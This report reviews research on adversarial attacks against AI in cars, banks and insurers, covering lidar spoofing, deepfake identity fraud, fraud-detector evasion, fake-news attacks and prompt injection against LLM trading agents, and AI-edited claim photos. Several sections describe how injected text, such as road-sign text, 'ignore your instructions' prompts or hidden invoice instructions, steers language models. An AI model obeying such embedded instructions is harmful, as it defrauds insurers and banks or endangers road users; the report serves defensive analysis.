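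Until recently, researchers had spoofed lidar only at short range and at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds the lidar with an infrared camera and uses a motor to keep a laser pointed at it. The device attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The removal attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance. At that speed, the attacker has between five and six seconds.

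The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. Some newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats injection attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. Other newer lidars send pulses at particular intervals and ignore reflections that do not match, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues overcame fingerprinting by firing so rapidly that some pulses matched by chance. They fired only while the lidar was scanning the target area, so that the laser did not overheat. A more elaborate pattern would be harder to match but would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

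Sato and colleagues also made a vehicle running real driving software crash into a dummy car. For safety, they did this removal test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The experiments therefore show that the laser works at 60 km/h and that a blinded vehicle can crash, but not that the attack can cause a crash at 60 km/h.

Better recognition models might offer some protection. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a lidar benchmark unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, simulated both kinds of attack on recorded drives and tested nine models, four of which are shown in the table. The ranges cover different strengths of attack. The score without an attack is a standard measure of accuracy, and higher is better.

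| Model | Score without an attack | Injection succeeded | Removal succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one lidar frame) | 65.7 | 10–32% | 77–100% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 68.6 | 11–37% | 68–100% |
| MSF-8f (8 lidar frames) | 74.4 | 14–54% | 54–99% |
| PTT (32 lidar frames) | 74.9 | 14–50% | 50–99% |

The more accurate models resisted removal better but were easier to deceive with false objects. A carmaker that chose the most accurate model on the usual benchmark would therefore unknowingly choose one more vulnerable to injection. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method in which developers copy recorded cars into other scenes to give the model more examples. The copies look much like injected objects, so the model learns to accept injected objects too. The evidence for this is indirect. When the researchers gave one model a memory of which spaces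 had been occupied, it resisted removal slightly better but injection slightly worse.

LoGoNet's results also show that adding a camera does not guarantee an independent check, because the camera may not correct a model that has learned to rely mainly on lidar for an object's position. Using more frames helped only partly. One model that used four frames recovered almost immediately when the attack stopped, but it missed the hidden car nearly half the time as soon as the attack began, because it gave most weight to the newest frame.

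These figures come from simulation, and nobody has yet checked the ranking of the models with real lasers. The test also counted a hidden car as missed if the model detected it but located it inaccurately, so some of the successful removals might not have led to a crash.

A vehicle can also use lidar to locate itself, by matching the points it detects to a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that false points in changing patterns can shift the vehicle's estimate of its position even in cities, where many landmarks had previously made this difficult. Their defence compares the lidar's estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. A roadside laser cannot affect these sensors, so they provide independent evidence, which a second view of the same scene may not.

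### Driving systems that use language models

Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to interpret the road and decide what to do. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts these systems with older designs that separate perception, prediction and planning. The newer systems can explain their decisions in words and may cope better with unusual situations. But when one model does several of these jobs, a misread image can affect all of them, and other software has fewer chances to catch the mistake.

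*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses a driving simulator to test printed-patch attacks on driving systems that use vision-language models. The patches, generated by a black-box attack, are meant to make the car overlook a pedestrian at a crossing in one scenario and steer wrongly on a motorway in another. Because the simulated car keeps driving on its own decisions, the test can measure the consequences of a mistake as well as whether one occurs, which makes it a better design than counting wrong answers on still images.

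All the systems in this comparison rely on cameras alone, so they have no lidar or radar data that could expose an error caused by a patch. If a patch made for one system also works on another, an attacker could prepare it on a free system. Language models also process text in images, so a written sign could act as an indirect prompt injection. The models' explanations might help engineers investigate afterwards, but a model that has misread the road can give a fluent explanation of the wrong scene. The tests of sign recognition demonstrated that results from open-source systems in a simulator do not show how often such attacks would succeed on a commercial car.

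### Whether driver takeover is a defence

An attentive driver is a safeguard against most of these attacks because they do not deceive people. The driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it, or a parked car that the lidar no longer detects.

Drivers' reaction times limit how much it helps to have them take back control. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, with means in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In an earlier simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who faced no emergency took about 2 to 26 seconds.

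At 60 km/h, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Braking takes another 20 metres, so the driver must start reacting at least 65 metres before the obstacle. In the lidar experiment, the attack kept working until the car was 20 metres away, which leaves 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself will usually react too late.

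The attack may be even harder to handle than these studies suggest, because most of them measured drivers' response to an alarm. A car deceived by an attack detects no fault and raises no alarm. When an attack hides an object, the only warning is that the car fails to slow down, and drivers who have come to trust the car may not notice.

A false sign makes the automated car brake for no visible reason, and its driver has to press the accelerator to override it. The driver of the car behind has even less time to react and has no control over the automated car.

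Driver takeover is most useful against slow or mild attacks, such as a false speed limit that the car only displays. It is a poor defence when an attack hides an obstacle from a fast-moving car. It is weaker still at level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, and a level 4 vehicle may have nobody to take over. These vehicles need a built-in fallback, such as separate emergency braking that uses radar, or a controlled stop when sensor readings conflict. However, a controlled stop is less safe in a motorway lane than on a quiet street, and an attacker could trigger one.

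### How the car industry ranks threats

The EU's AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, which sets the main security duties. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard on road vehicle cybersecurity, describes the industry's method of threat analysis. Engineers first list what needs protection and how an attacker could damage it, then rate each threat on two scales.

Impact ratings range from negligible to severe and cover safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. Feasibility ratings range from very low to high. One way to rate feasibility is to consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack needs, and how long the opportunity lasts. Like the FDA's approach to medical devices, this method avoids estimating how often attacks occur. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it,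 share it (for example, through insurance) or accept it.

The table applies an example matrix from the standard to three attacks. The feasibility and impact ratings are invented.

| Attack | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False speed limit, which the car only displays | High | Negligible | 1 |
| The same false speed limit, which the car obeys by braking hard | High | Severe | 5 |
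| Laser that hides a parked car from the lidar | Low | Severe | 3 |

The first two rows involve the same poster and could involve the same recognition model, but the risk differs because the planner uses the result differently. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the risk without a more robust model, for example by having the car ignore a sudden drop in the speed limit to 5 km/h on a motorway unless a map or another source confirms it. Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands that offered sign recognition and found no evidence that 12 of them used any source other than the camera.

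The laser attack rates low for feasibility because it needs special equipment and skill, but the rating should rise if someone starts selling a ready-made device.

UN Regulation 155 legally requires this kind of analysis in the EU and many other countries. Since July 2024, it has applied to almost all new cars sold in the EU. Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car, an authority must approve both the company's system for managing cybersecurity and the protection of the car itself. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year. Manufacturers may use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to organise this work. The United States has no equivalent rule and relies mainly on voluntary guidance.

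The regulation's list of threats mostly covers servers, wireless connections, software updates and stored data. It mentions false satellite-navigation signals, but an attack using a roadside poster fits none of its main headings well. The duty to monitor is also harder to meet for such attacks, because a break-in over the internet may leave traces in a log, whereas a poster leaves evidence only if the car keeps the camera images from just before it braked.

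ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a safety specification for AI in road vehicles, in a format that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it have to show that errors in a vehicle's AI components do not create unreasonable risk. It covers training data, testing and monitoring on the road. It mainly addresses a model's own shortcomings, while ISO/SAE 21434 addresses deliberate attacks. A sticker placed on a stop sign to fool the model involves both, because the attacker exploits a shortcoming of the model. If the safety and security teams each assume that the other has covered this attack, nobody will test for it.

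### When attacks may be argued out of scope

Some developers decide they do not need to consider adversarial examples. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building an AI system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough. Its example is a driverless regional train whose camera model marks which pixels show the track.

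For natural robustness, the developers must test the model under conditions such as fog, dust on the lens and sensor noise, and meet a threshold for each. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attacks because, according to the project's risk analysis, somebody is extremely unlikely to create adversarial examples to hijack the train, and because researchers disagree about whether testing and training against such examples is worthwhile. The method requires the developers to write down their argument for excluding attacks, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways has to approve it.

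Recording the exclusion in this way is good practice, but the reasons given for it are weaker. The first reason, low likelihood, is hard to establish when nobody has reliable figures. The second concerns whether a particular remedy works, not whether the threat exists. The approving team is also not required to include a security expert, although security experts are most likely to know what attackers can do.

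A stronger argument would be that an attacker can do the same harm more easily in another way. Someone who wants to derail a train can put a heavy object on the track, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. The developers must protect the train against obstacles in any case. If that protection does not depend on the track model, it also limits the harm an adversarial example could cause. The developers would still have to check whether an attacker could defeat both the protection and the track model with one action.

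The same argument is harder to make for a car. Anyone can hang a poster beside a public road, and DiffSign posters have already worked on two commercial cars. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to hide it, so a manufacturer could reasonably give hiding attacks a low priority. A false sign has no such easy substitute, because other people would notice a copy of a real sign and probably remove it. A manufacturer whose cars brake automatically for signs would therefore struggle to justify leaving false signs out of its threat model.

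## Attacks on banking, credit and trading systems

An attacker who deceives a bank's model can make money from it, whereas putting up a false road sign seldom earns anything. Card fraud alone cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024 (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *FraudBench*). Attackers in this sector will spend time and money on an attack as long as it brings in more than it costs.

### From the loan application to the payment

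Suppose a woman applies online for a loan from a bank she has never used. She photographs her passport and films her face, and software compares the two. A credit model then uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely she is to default. The bank lends automatically if the risk is low, refuses if it is high, and sends cases in between to an employee. When she later uses the money to buy a car, a fraud detector compares the payment with her earlier ones and gives it a suspicion score. Analysts examine the payments with the highest scores, and the rest go through.

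A thief with a stolen passport has to get past the identity check and the credit model, while one with a stolen card or password only has to get past the fraud detector. The AI Act exempts fraud detectors from its high-risk credit category.

A bank can typically inspect about 1 percent of its transactions by hand, according to *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020). If the bank handles 100,000 payments a month, analysts see the 1,000 ranked most suspicious, and the rest go through even if an analyst would have found them odd. A card thief therefore usually has to deceive only the software, whereas an attacker who alters a medical scan may also have to deceive a doctor.

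### An attacker who learns from every refusal

In most laboratory attacks, the attacker tests inputs before attacking. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a card thief has no separate trial stage. Every payment is both a test and an attempt to steal, and the thief may lose the card if the payment is refused. A thief who uses nine of ten cards to learn what works has only one left to profit from. The thief also has to hurry, because the bank may update its detector.

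Lunghi and colleagues built an attack around this trade-off using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The program chooses the fields a thief controls, such as the amount, and earns a point for each fraud the detector accepts. It doesn't need access to the cardholder's past payments. They report that the attack was effective against two detectors on three datasets, but these tests were simulations, and a small gang might run out of cards before the program had learned much.

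A loan applicant often learns more from a refusal than a card thief does. American law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. These reasons protect honest applicants, but a dishonest one can use them to work out which entry to change. The bank can limit how often one person applies, but the attacker can use another stolen identity or go to another bank.

As with false road signs, an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a check wrongly accepts one false attempt in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

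### How remote identity checks fail

In a remote identity check, the software first examines whether the document looks genuine and whether the face in the video matches the photograph on the document. It then runs a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person, for instance by prompting the applicant to turn their head.

A deepfake lets an attacker show the face that matches a stolen identity document. If the attacker plays the deepfake on a screen in front of a phone, the liveness check may detect reflections or the edge of the screen. In an injection attack, these signs are absent because the attacker feeds the video directly into the bank's software in place of the camera's picture. The check fails because it examines what the video shows without verifying that a camera recorded it. Better face recognition would not fix this, because the bank needs evidence about the device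 and the app that sent the video.

In 2021 Eigner and colleagues described deepfakes in online account opening as a possible future problem. In August 2023 Hong Kong police announced that they had arrested members of a gang that had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. The gang had used deepfakes to deceive face recognition at least 20 times. Fraudsters caused a much larger documented loss, $77 million, after passing a Chinese tax office's face check, although the victim was not a bank.

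Official figures are a poor guide to how often criminals use deepfakes against banks. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, but it gave no total. The British government projected in early 2025 that people would share 8 million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. That projection suggests deepfakes have become easy to make, but it covers every kind and doesn't measure how many get past banks.

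Banks can ask for evidence that does not depend on the video. Many passports contain a chip with the issuing country's digital signature, which is very hard to forge. The chip shows that the passport is genuine but not that the applicant is its owner, so a bank might also ask for a small transfer from an existing account in the same name. These requirements exclude honest applicants who lack such a passport or account.

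### What an applicant can change

An image attack can usually change any pixel slightly. A loan application is a row of separate fields, and the allowed set S(x) has a different shape. The applicant cannot alter some fields, such as the record held by a credit bureau. Other fields have to agree with each other, and a false entry may cost money to support. The attack then becomes

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to

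x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every field j that the attacker cannot change,

gₖ(x′) = 0 for every rule k, and

c(x, x′) ≤ B.

As before, the loss L measures how wrong the model f is about the altered record x′. The function gₖ measures how badly a record breaks rule k, c is the cost of the changes, and B is the attacker's budget.

In an invented example, a thief uses a stolen name to apply for a 20-month interest-free loan and does not intend to repay it. The bank adds up risk points and lends if the total is 58 or less.

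| Field | True or first value | What the thief can do | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | Raise it, at €50 in forged papers per €100 | Minus 1 point per €100 |
| Loan amount | €12,000 | Ask for less | Plus 1 point per €1,000 |
| Monthly instalment | €600 | Nothing directly, since it is the amount divided by 20 | Plus 1 point per €10 |
| Missed payments, from the credit bureau | 2 | Nothing | Plus 10 points each |

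The application scores 72 points, so the bank refuses it. An attack that ignored the rules might set the missed payments to zero, which gives 52 points, or lower the instalment to €460 and leave the loan at €12,000, which gives 58. The thief can do neither, because the first change would contradict the credit bureau's records and the second would make the instalment inconsistent with the loan amount.

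Suppose the thief has a budget of €400 for forged papers. That buys €800 of false income and removes 8 points. Asking for €1,000 less removes 1 point for the amount and 5 for the instalment, which brings the total to exactly 58. The thief spends €400 and receives €11,000. Lowering the risk further would raise the model's loss, which the formula assumes an attacker wants to maximise, but the thief would stop here because he wants as much money as possible and would get a smaller loan.

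If the bank confirms every income with the employer, income becomes another field that the thief cannot change. He can still get a loan of about €9,660 by asking for less, which reduces his profit by only €940. A smaller loan is safer if the borrower means to repay, so the credit model is accurate for honest applicants. To stop this thief, the bank has to discover that he is using somebody else's name.

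### How defences rank once the rules apply

Tests that ignore these rules can make a weak model look strong because they use a poor attack. Zeng and colleagues attacked a model that predicts loan defaults, using records from Lending Club, an American online lender. When they let the attack change any field and discarded the impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they built the rules into the search and let it change only the fields a borrower controls, the average rose to 2,832.3, with the same limit on the size of changes.

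The two kinds of restriction can also have opposite effects. On a dataset of online card payments, enforcing the rules during the search produced more valid attacks, but limiting the search to fields the attacker controls suppressed them.

Many researchers have used the weaker method. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, cites a study in which up to 99 percent of the generated records broke the rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that respecting the rules added little computing time, so computing time is a weak reason to ignore them.

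The largest comparison of defences is *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which covers more than 200 models and five datasets. One dataset contains 1.2 million Lending Club loans, with 28 fields and nine rules. The attack first follows the gradient, then uses an evolutionary search that keeps and recombines the most promising records. The table shows results on the loans for five neural-network designs, before and after adversarial training.

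| Design | Accuracy, ordinary training | Under attack | Accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |

With ordinary training, the five designs are within about three points of each other in accuracy, and the least accurate is by far the most robust. A bank that chose by accuracy alone would pick TabTransformer, which loses most of its accuracy under attack. Adversarial training reverses the order, rescuing TabTransformer and RLN but ruining STG and TabNet. A bank therefore cannot assume a defence that works for one design will work for another.

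TabTransformer became more accurate when defended, unlike most image models. But the scores seem to count only loans that went bad, since a model would be unlikely to score zero if they also counted repaid loans. The gain may therefore have come from refusing more applicants, including some who would have repaid.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a newer kind of model on the same loans. A tabular foundation model reads up to about 10,000 labelled examples and then classifies new records without further training. The two models they tested had robust accuracies of 8.5 and 10.2 percent. Replacing the labelled examples with attacked versions raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9 to 41.2 percent. They also report 81.5 percent for STG with adversarial training. *TabularBench* reports 12.1 percent, and they say they reused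 its models, so STG's place in the ranking is unsettled.

Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the strongest of the defences they compared. Cutting extreme values back to a normal range was unreliable, which is unsurprising because a careful attacker does not need extreme values. None of these benchmarks measures the financial cost of a change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) states that its attacks do not fully represent a borrower's incentives or the lender's checks.

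### Evading a fraud detector

A thief can set few of a payment's fields freely. The customer supplies the amount, time and recipient, and the bank's software adds quantities such as the number of payments in the past week and the average amount over 30 days. An attack on the model's inputs may require a combination of these quantities that no real payment could produce.

Carminati and colleagues worked around this in an experiment with about a million genuine transfers from one banking group. Their simulated thief had an old set of bank data and a month of each victim's payments, which a real thief might obtain by infecting the victim's device. He trained a substitute detector on the old data, used it to screen possible transfers, and made only those it classified as normal. The genuine data contained no labelled frauds, so experts invented frauds to train and test the detectors. The table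 shows how many of the experts' frauds each detector caught, and how many of the thief's screened transfers it caught when he knew nothing about the detector.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Screened frauds caught (plan of 20 × €2,500 per victim) | Screened frauds caught (plan of 5 × €15,000) | Victims for whom the bank noticed the larger frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 37% | 38% | 68% |
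| XGBoost | 93.6% | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 46% | 16% | 36% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 15% | 12% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 5% | 25% | 26% |

XGBoost was almost as good as the random forest on ordinary frauds but caught only about a third as many of the large screened ones. The bank would not have learned this from ordinary test results. Banksealer, the system the bank was using, caught few frauds of either kind. It was tested with the bank's own settings, which treated mainly foreign transfers as suspicious, so its poor result reflects those settings more than the attack.

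Complete knowledge of the detector did not necessarily bring the thief more money. Against the random forest, a thief who planned large frauds stole about €8.1 million with the old data, and the bank noticed the attack on 68 percent of his victims. With an exact copy of the detector, he stole €7.7 million and the bank noticed nothing. He made fewer transfers, all of which he knew would pass.

Carminati and colleagues doubt that many criminals could do this, because banks guard their data closely and thieves risk prosecution. Lunghi and colleagues add that infecting each victim's device is much harder than stealing a card. The experiment also used invented frauds, and its newest payments date from February 2015. It is better evidence of large differences between detectors under attack than of how much a bank would lose today.

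Missed frauds can also poison the next version of a detector, because many banks retrain on payments they believe are genuine. Paladini, Monti and colleagues study such attacks and possible countermeasures in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. A bank could wait until customers have had time to dispute a payment before training on it, but the detector would then learn about new kinds of fraud later.

### False news and trading models

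Some investors now let language models read the news and place orders for them. An attacker can influence such a trading agent by planting false news, without access to the investor's account. In 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what an attacker can do with only an ordinary social media account. They added invented news to the information a trading agent received on 15 American stocks, and recorded about 10,000 simulated decisions. The agent was a short program built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares it traded.

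Invented news succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for prompt injection, which told the agent to ignore its instructions. Two of the invented texts, each about 30 words long, worked on all 15 shares. The agent's job is to react to news, so it can act on a false report without breaking any rule.

The agent responded to signs of credibility more than to the claim. Removing a named source or the word "BREAKING" from an otherwise identical report cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero. Success also depended on what the agent had planned to do. A set of false market indicators changed its decision 91 percent of the time when it had been about to hold its shares, but 12 percent of the time when it had been about to buy.

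A larger model, GPT-4o, resisted some kinds of false information completely, but invented facts still worked 93 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was no better. When several agents debated the decision, attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time. When one agent collected the others' views and decided alone, the rate fell to 9 percent. Filtering by content is unlikely to solve the problem, because a genuine report of a chief executive's arrest looks just like a false one. The agent has to check where the report came from and whether other outlets confirm it, which causes a delay that a fast trader may not want.

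These figures measure how easily an attacker can change a decision, but not how much money the attacker could make, because a changed order for a few shares counts as much as the sale of an entire portfolio.

### When one attack works on many firms

Suppose ten banks use separately built fraud detectors, and a trick has a 10 percent chance of working on each. If the chances are independent, the trick works on one bank on average and almost never on all ten. If all ten banks rent the same detector, the average is still one, but there is a 10 percent chance that the trick works on all of them. A thief can also use what they learn from refusals at one bank against the other nine.

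An attack prepared on one model can also work on another that was built separately. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks prepared on tabular foundation models also worked on random forests and XGBoost, the kinds of model that many banks use. An attacker needs relatively few examples to set up a foundation model as a substitute for the target, which makes this easier than training a substitute from scratch.

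Trading agents that share a weakness can crash a market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested three language models newer than those in the news experiment, and each sold an entire holding after one false headline. The paper then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved like these models. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, because all of them sold everything within one decision cycle. The trading pause that American exchanges use to interrupt sudden price falls did not start in any of 300 runs.

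An automatic halt outside the language model, combined with firm limits on losses, prevented the simulated crash. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt. The crash depends on the simulation's assumptions, including how many agents read the same headline, but the remedy is easy to implement and does not require a model that can recognise false news.

Sharing a fraud-detection model also has advantages. A supplier that sees fraud at ten banks can recognise a new trick sooner and correct all ten detectors at once. Small banks, which might otherwise have to build weaker models, could rent the shared detector and still keep some independent rules, such as a delay on large payments to new recipients.

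### What supervisors say, and how banks must test

In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that trading models might act alike in a crisis. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72 percent of American banks had no way to switch off an AI model quickly or no procedure for reporting its failures.

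The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the method.

The firm chooses the critical functions to test, such as its payment service. An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how, in effect building a threat model. The testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them information or access so they can try the later stages. Afterwards the testers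 and defenders replay the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

The secrecy makes this a test of resilience as well as robustness, since it shows whether staff notice an intruder and how they respond. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation. Threat-led tests are risky because the testers could crash a working payment system or expose customers' data, so the authorities exclude firms for which such a test is not justified.

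The regulation's description of the testing method does not mention AI models. Testers could include a fraud detector if it supports a critical function, but a few attempted frauds would be too few to measure its error rate, so the bank would still need to test it separately on many altered records. Three years is also a long time between tests when AI is making break-ins cheaper. Authorities can respond without new legislation by expecting the study of likely attackers to include criminals who use the latest models.

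Firms can also run tests jointly. For example, if several banks rent the same fraud detector, they could try the same attack against every bank and see whether any bank's own rules stop the fraudulent payment.

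## Attacks on insurance claims and pricing

An insurance customer can attack an insurer under their own name, because the insurer relies on the claimant to supply the evidence. Identity checks help banks because a thief usually has to pose as somebody else, but they do little to stop a false insurance claim, since the customer is entitled to log in, upload photographs and file a claim.

### From the photograph to the payment

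Suppose a driver scrapes her car door on a gatepost. She opens her insurer's app, photographs the damage and uploads a garage's invoice. One model identifies the damaged parts and estimates the repair at €900. A second model gives the claim a fraud score, based partly on her earlier claims and how recently she bought the policy. If the claim is under €1,500 and the score is low, the insurer pays immediately. Otherwise, an employee reviews it.

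In a motor claim, the driver controls the photographs and the garage controls the invoice. In a health claim, the hospital controls the bill. Each of them may gain from a larger payment.

AI is already common in insurance. Of the insurers that answered a survey, 50 percent of non-life insurers and 24 percent of life insurers were using it, according to the *Impact Assessment Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). EIOPA is an EU body that coordinates national supervisors. The survey covered every use of AI, so it does not measure how many insurers pay claims without human review.

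### Fakes that fool people and attacks that fool only the model

A driver could use an image generator to add a large dent to a photograph of her car. The damage model would then correctly report that the picture shows a dent. Even a model with perfect robust accuracy would approve the payment, because the picture itself misrepresents the car. An employee who saw only the picture would probably make the same mistake.

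She could instead leave the scrape unaltered and add a calculated pattern, invisible to people, that makes the model estimate €1,400. Or the garage could hide an instruction in its invoice for a language model to approve the claim. An employee who looked at the door or read the visible invoice would find nothing to justify the result. As with medical images, human review is therefore a reasonable defence against attacks on the model, but it works poorly against a convincing fake.

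Some cruder tricks no longer work well. *CarDD* (2022), a collection of labelled photographs for training damage models, includes a test that imitates a fraudster submitting a picture of an undamaged car. The researchers mixed 500 such pictures with 374 of real damage and used a filter to remove the undamaged cars before the models looked for damage. One model's overall accuracy score fell by only 1.2 percent, although it became much worse at finding small damage. Li, Shen and Dong (2018), in *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence*, built software to catch people who claim twice for the same dent. It locates the damage in a photograph and compares it with earlier claims.

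Image generators make both defences less useful because a fraudster can now add damage to a photograph of any car. Switch Labs, a software company, describes a case from Allianz UK in which someone copied a photograph of a van from its owner's business page on social media, used AI to add damage, and submitted the picture with a £1,000 invoice. The attack required no knowledge of the insurer's models. Most of the picture was genuine, which can mislead a detector designed to classify images as either wholly real or wholly generated.

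### How well people and software detect generated damage

*Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy Milliman, describes a test in which people tried to tell real photographs of car damage from AI-altered ones. Participants were right about half the time, and experienced professionals did no better than chance. Niels van der Laan of Milliman told the Dutch Association of Insurers that neither age nor experience made a significant difference.

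The most relevant test of software concerns refunds, which resemble small insurance claims. *FraudBench* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different project from the bank-fraud benchmark of the same name, uses customers' photographs of goods, meals and hotel rooms. It compares 1,012 photographs of real damage with 5,928 fakes, made by using each of six image generators to add damage to 988 photographs of undamaged items. The table shows results for three of the generators.

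| Who or what judged the pictures | GPT Image 2 fakes caught | Grok Imagine fakes caught | Qwen-Image-Edit fakes caught | Genuine photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.0% | 50.9% | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general-purpose model) | 15.8% | 19.9% | 69.2% | 98.2% |
| ForgeLens (specialised detector) | 96.7% | 15.8% | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| IAPL (specialised detector) | 97.3% | 89.5% | 99.4% | 49.9% |

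The 11 general-purpose models detected only 19.7 percent of the fakes on average. They did better on cracked or shattered items than on bent ones, which is a weakness for insurers that handle dented cars. The specialised detectors caught many more fakes, but one of them, IAPL, wrongly flagged half of the genuine photographs as fake. ForgeLens had the best overall result but missed most of the fakes made with Grok Imagine.

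Suppose an insurer uses ForgeLens on 10,000 claims, of which 200 contain fakes spread evenly across the six generators. At the measured rates, ForgeLens would catch about 170 fakes and flag about 421 honest customers. If the fraudsters all switched to Grok Imagine, ForgeLens would catch about 32 fakes and still flag about 421 honest customers. The fraudsters could find a generator that evades detection without knowing which detector the insurer uses, by submitting small claims with fakes from different generators and seeing which ones the insurer pays.

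Detection is also harder because a customer's phone, the upload form and the insurer's own software may each shrink or recompress a photograph before a detector examines it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that detectors that look for a generator's traces often perform badly on images from unfamiliar generators, and that their accuracy can fall almost to chance after such processing. Detectors that use the internal features of vision-language models performed better. This method differs from asking a chatbot whether a picture is real, which worked poorly in the refund test.

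*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured the effect of compression on detectors using 1,500 general pictures. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture, so guessing scores 0.5. Strong JPEG compression lowered the score of one version of a detector from 0.825 to 0.776 but raised that of another version from 0.740 to 0.762. An insurer therefore cannot apply a standard correction for compression and has to test its detector on photographs that have passed through its own software.

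Some good laboratory results may also partly reflect flaws in the datasets. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that in GenImage, a widely used dataset of genuine and generated pictures, only the genuine pictures were compressed. Detectors trained on it had partly learned to recognise compression. Compressing the generated pictures too made the detectors miss many more of them. The ForgeLens version in the table was trained on GenImage, so an insurer should check whether it has the same weakness.

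### What insurers' fraud figures can show

Published counts of AI-generated claims come from insurers and include only the claims they detect. TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports that Zurich UK found 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million in 12 months, and that one in five used evidence faked with the help of AI. Zurich published the analysis with Quantexa, a company that sells fraud-detection software. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports more than 18,400 suspect claims at Aviva, another large British insurer. Aviva said that a growing number contained AI-generated images but gave no figure. Its total was a record, but it included the Direct Line brands for the first time, as Aviva had just bought them.

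Counts of detected cases cannot show how common AI-generated evidence is in fraudulent claims. Suppose an insurer catches 60 percent of ordinary frauds but only 20 percent of those with AI-generated evidence. If it catches 800 ordinary frauds and 200 with AI-generated evidence, the latter make up 20 percent of detected frauds. The true totals would be about 1,333 and 1,000, so frauds with AI-generated evidence would make up 43 percent of all frauds. A better detector would also raise the count even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

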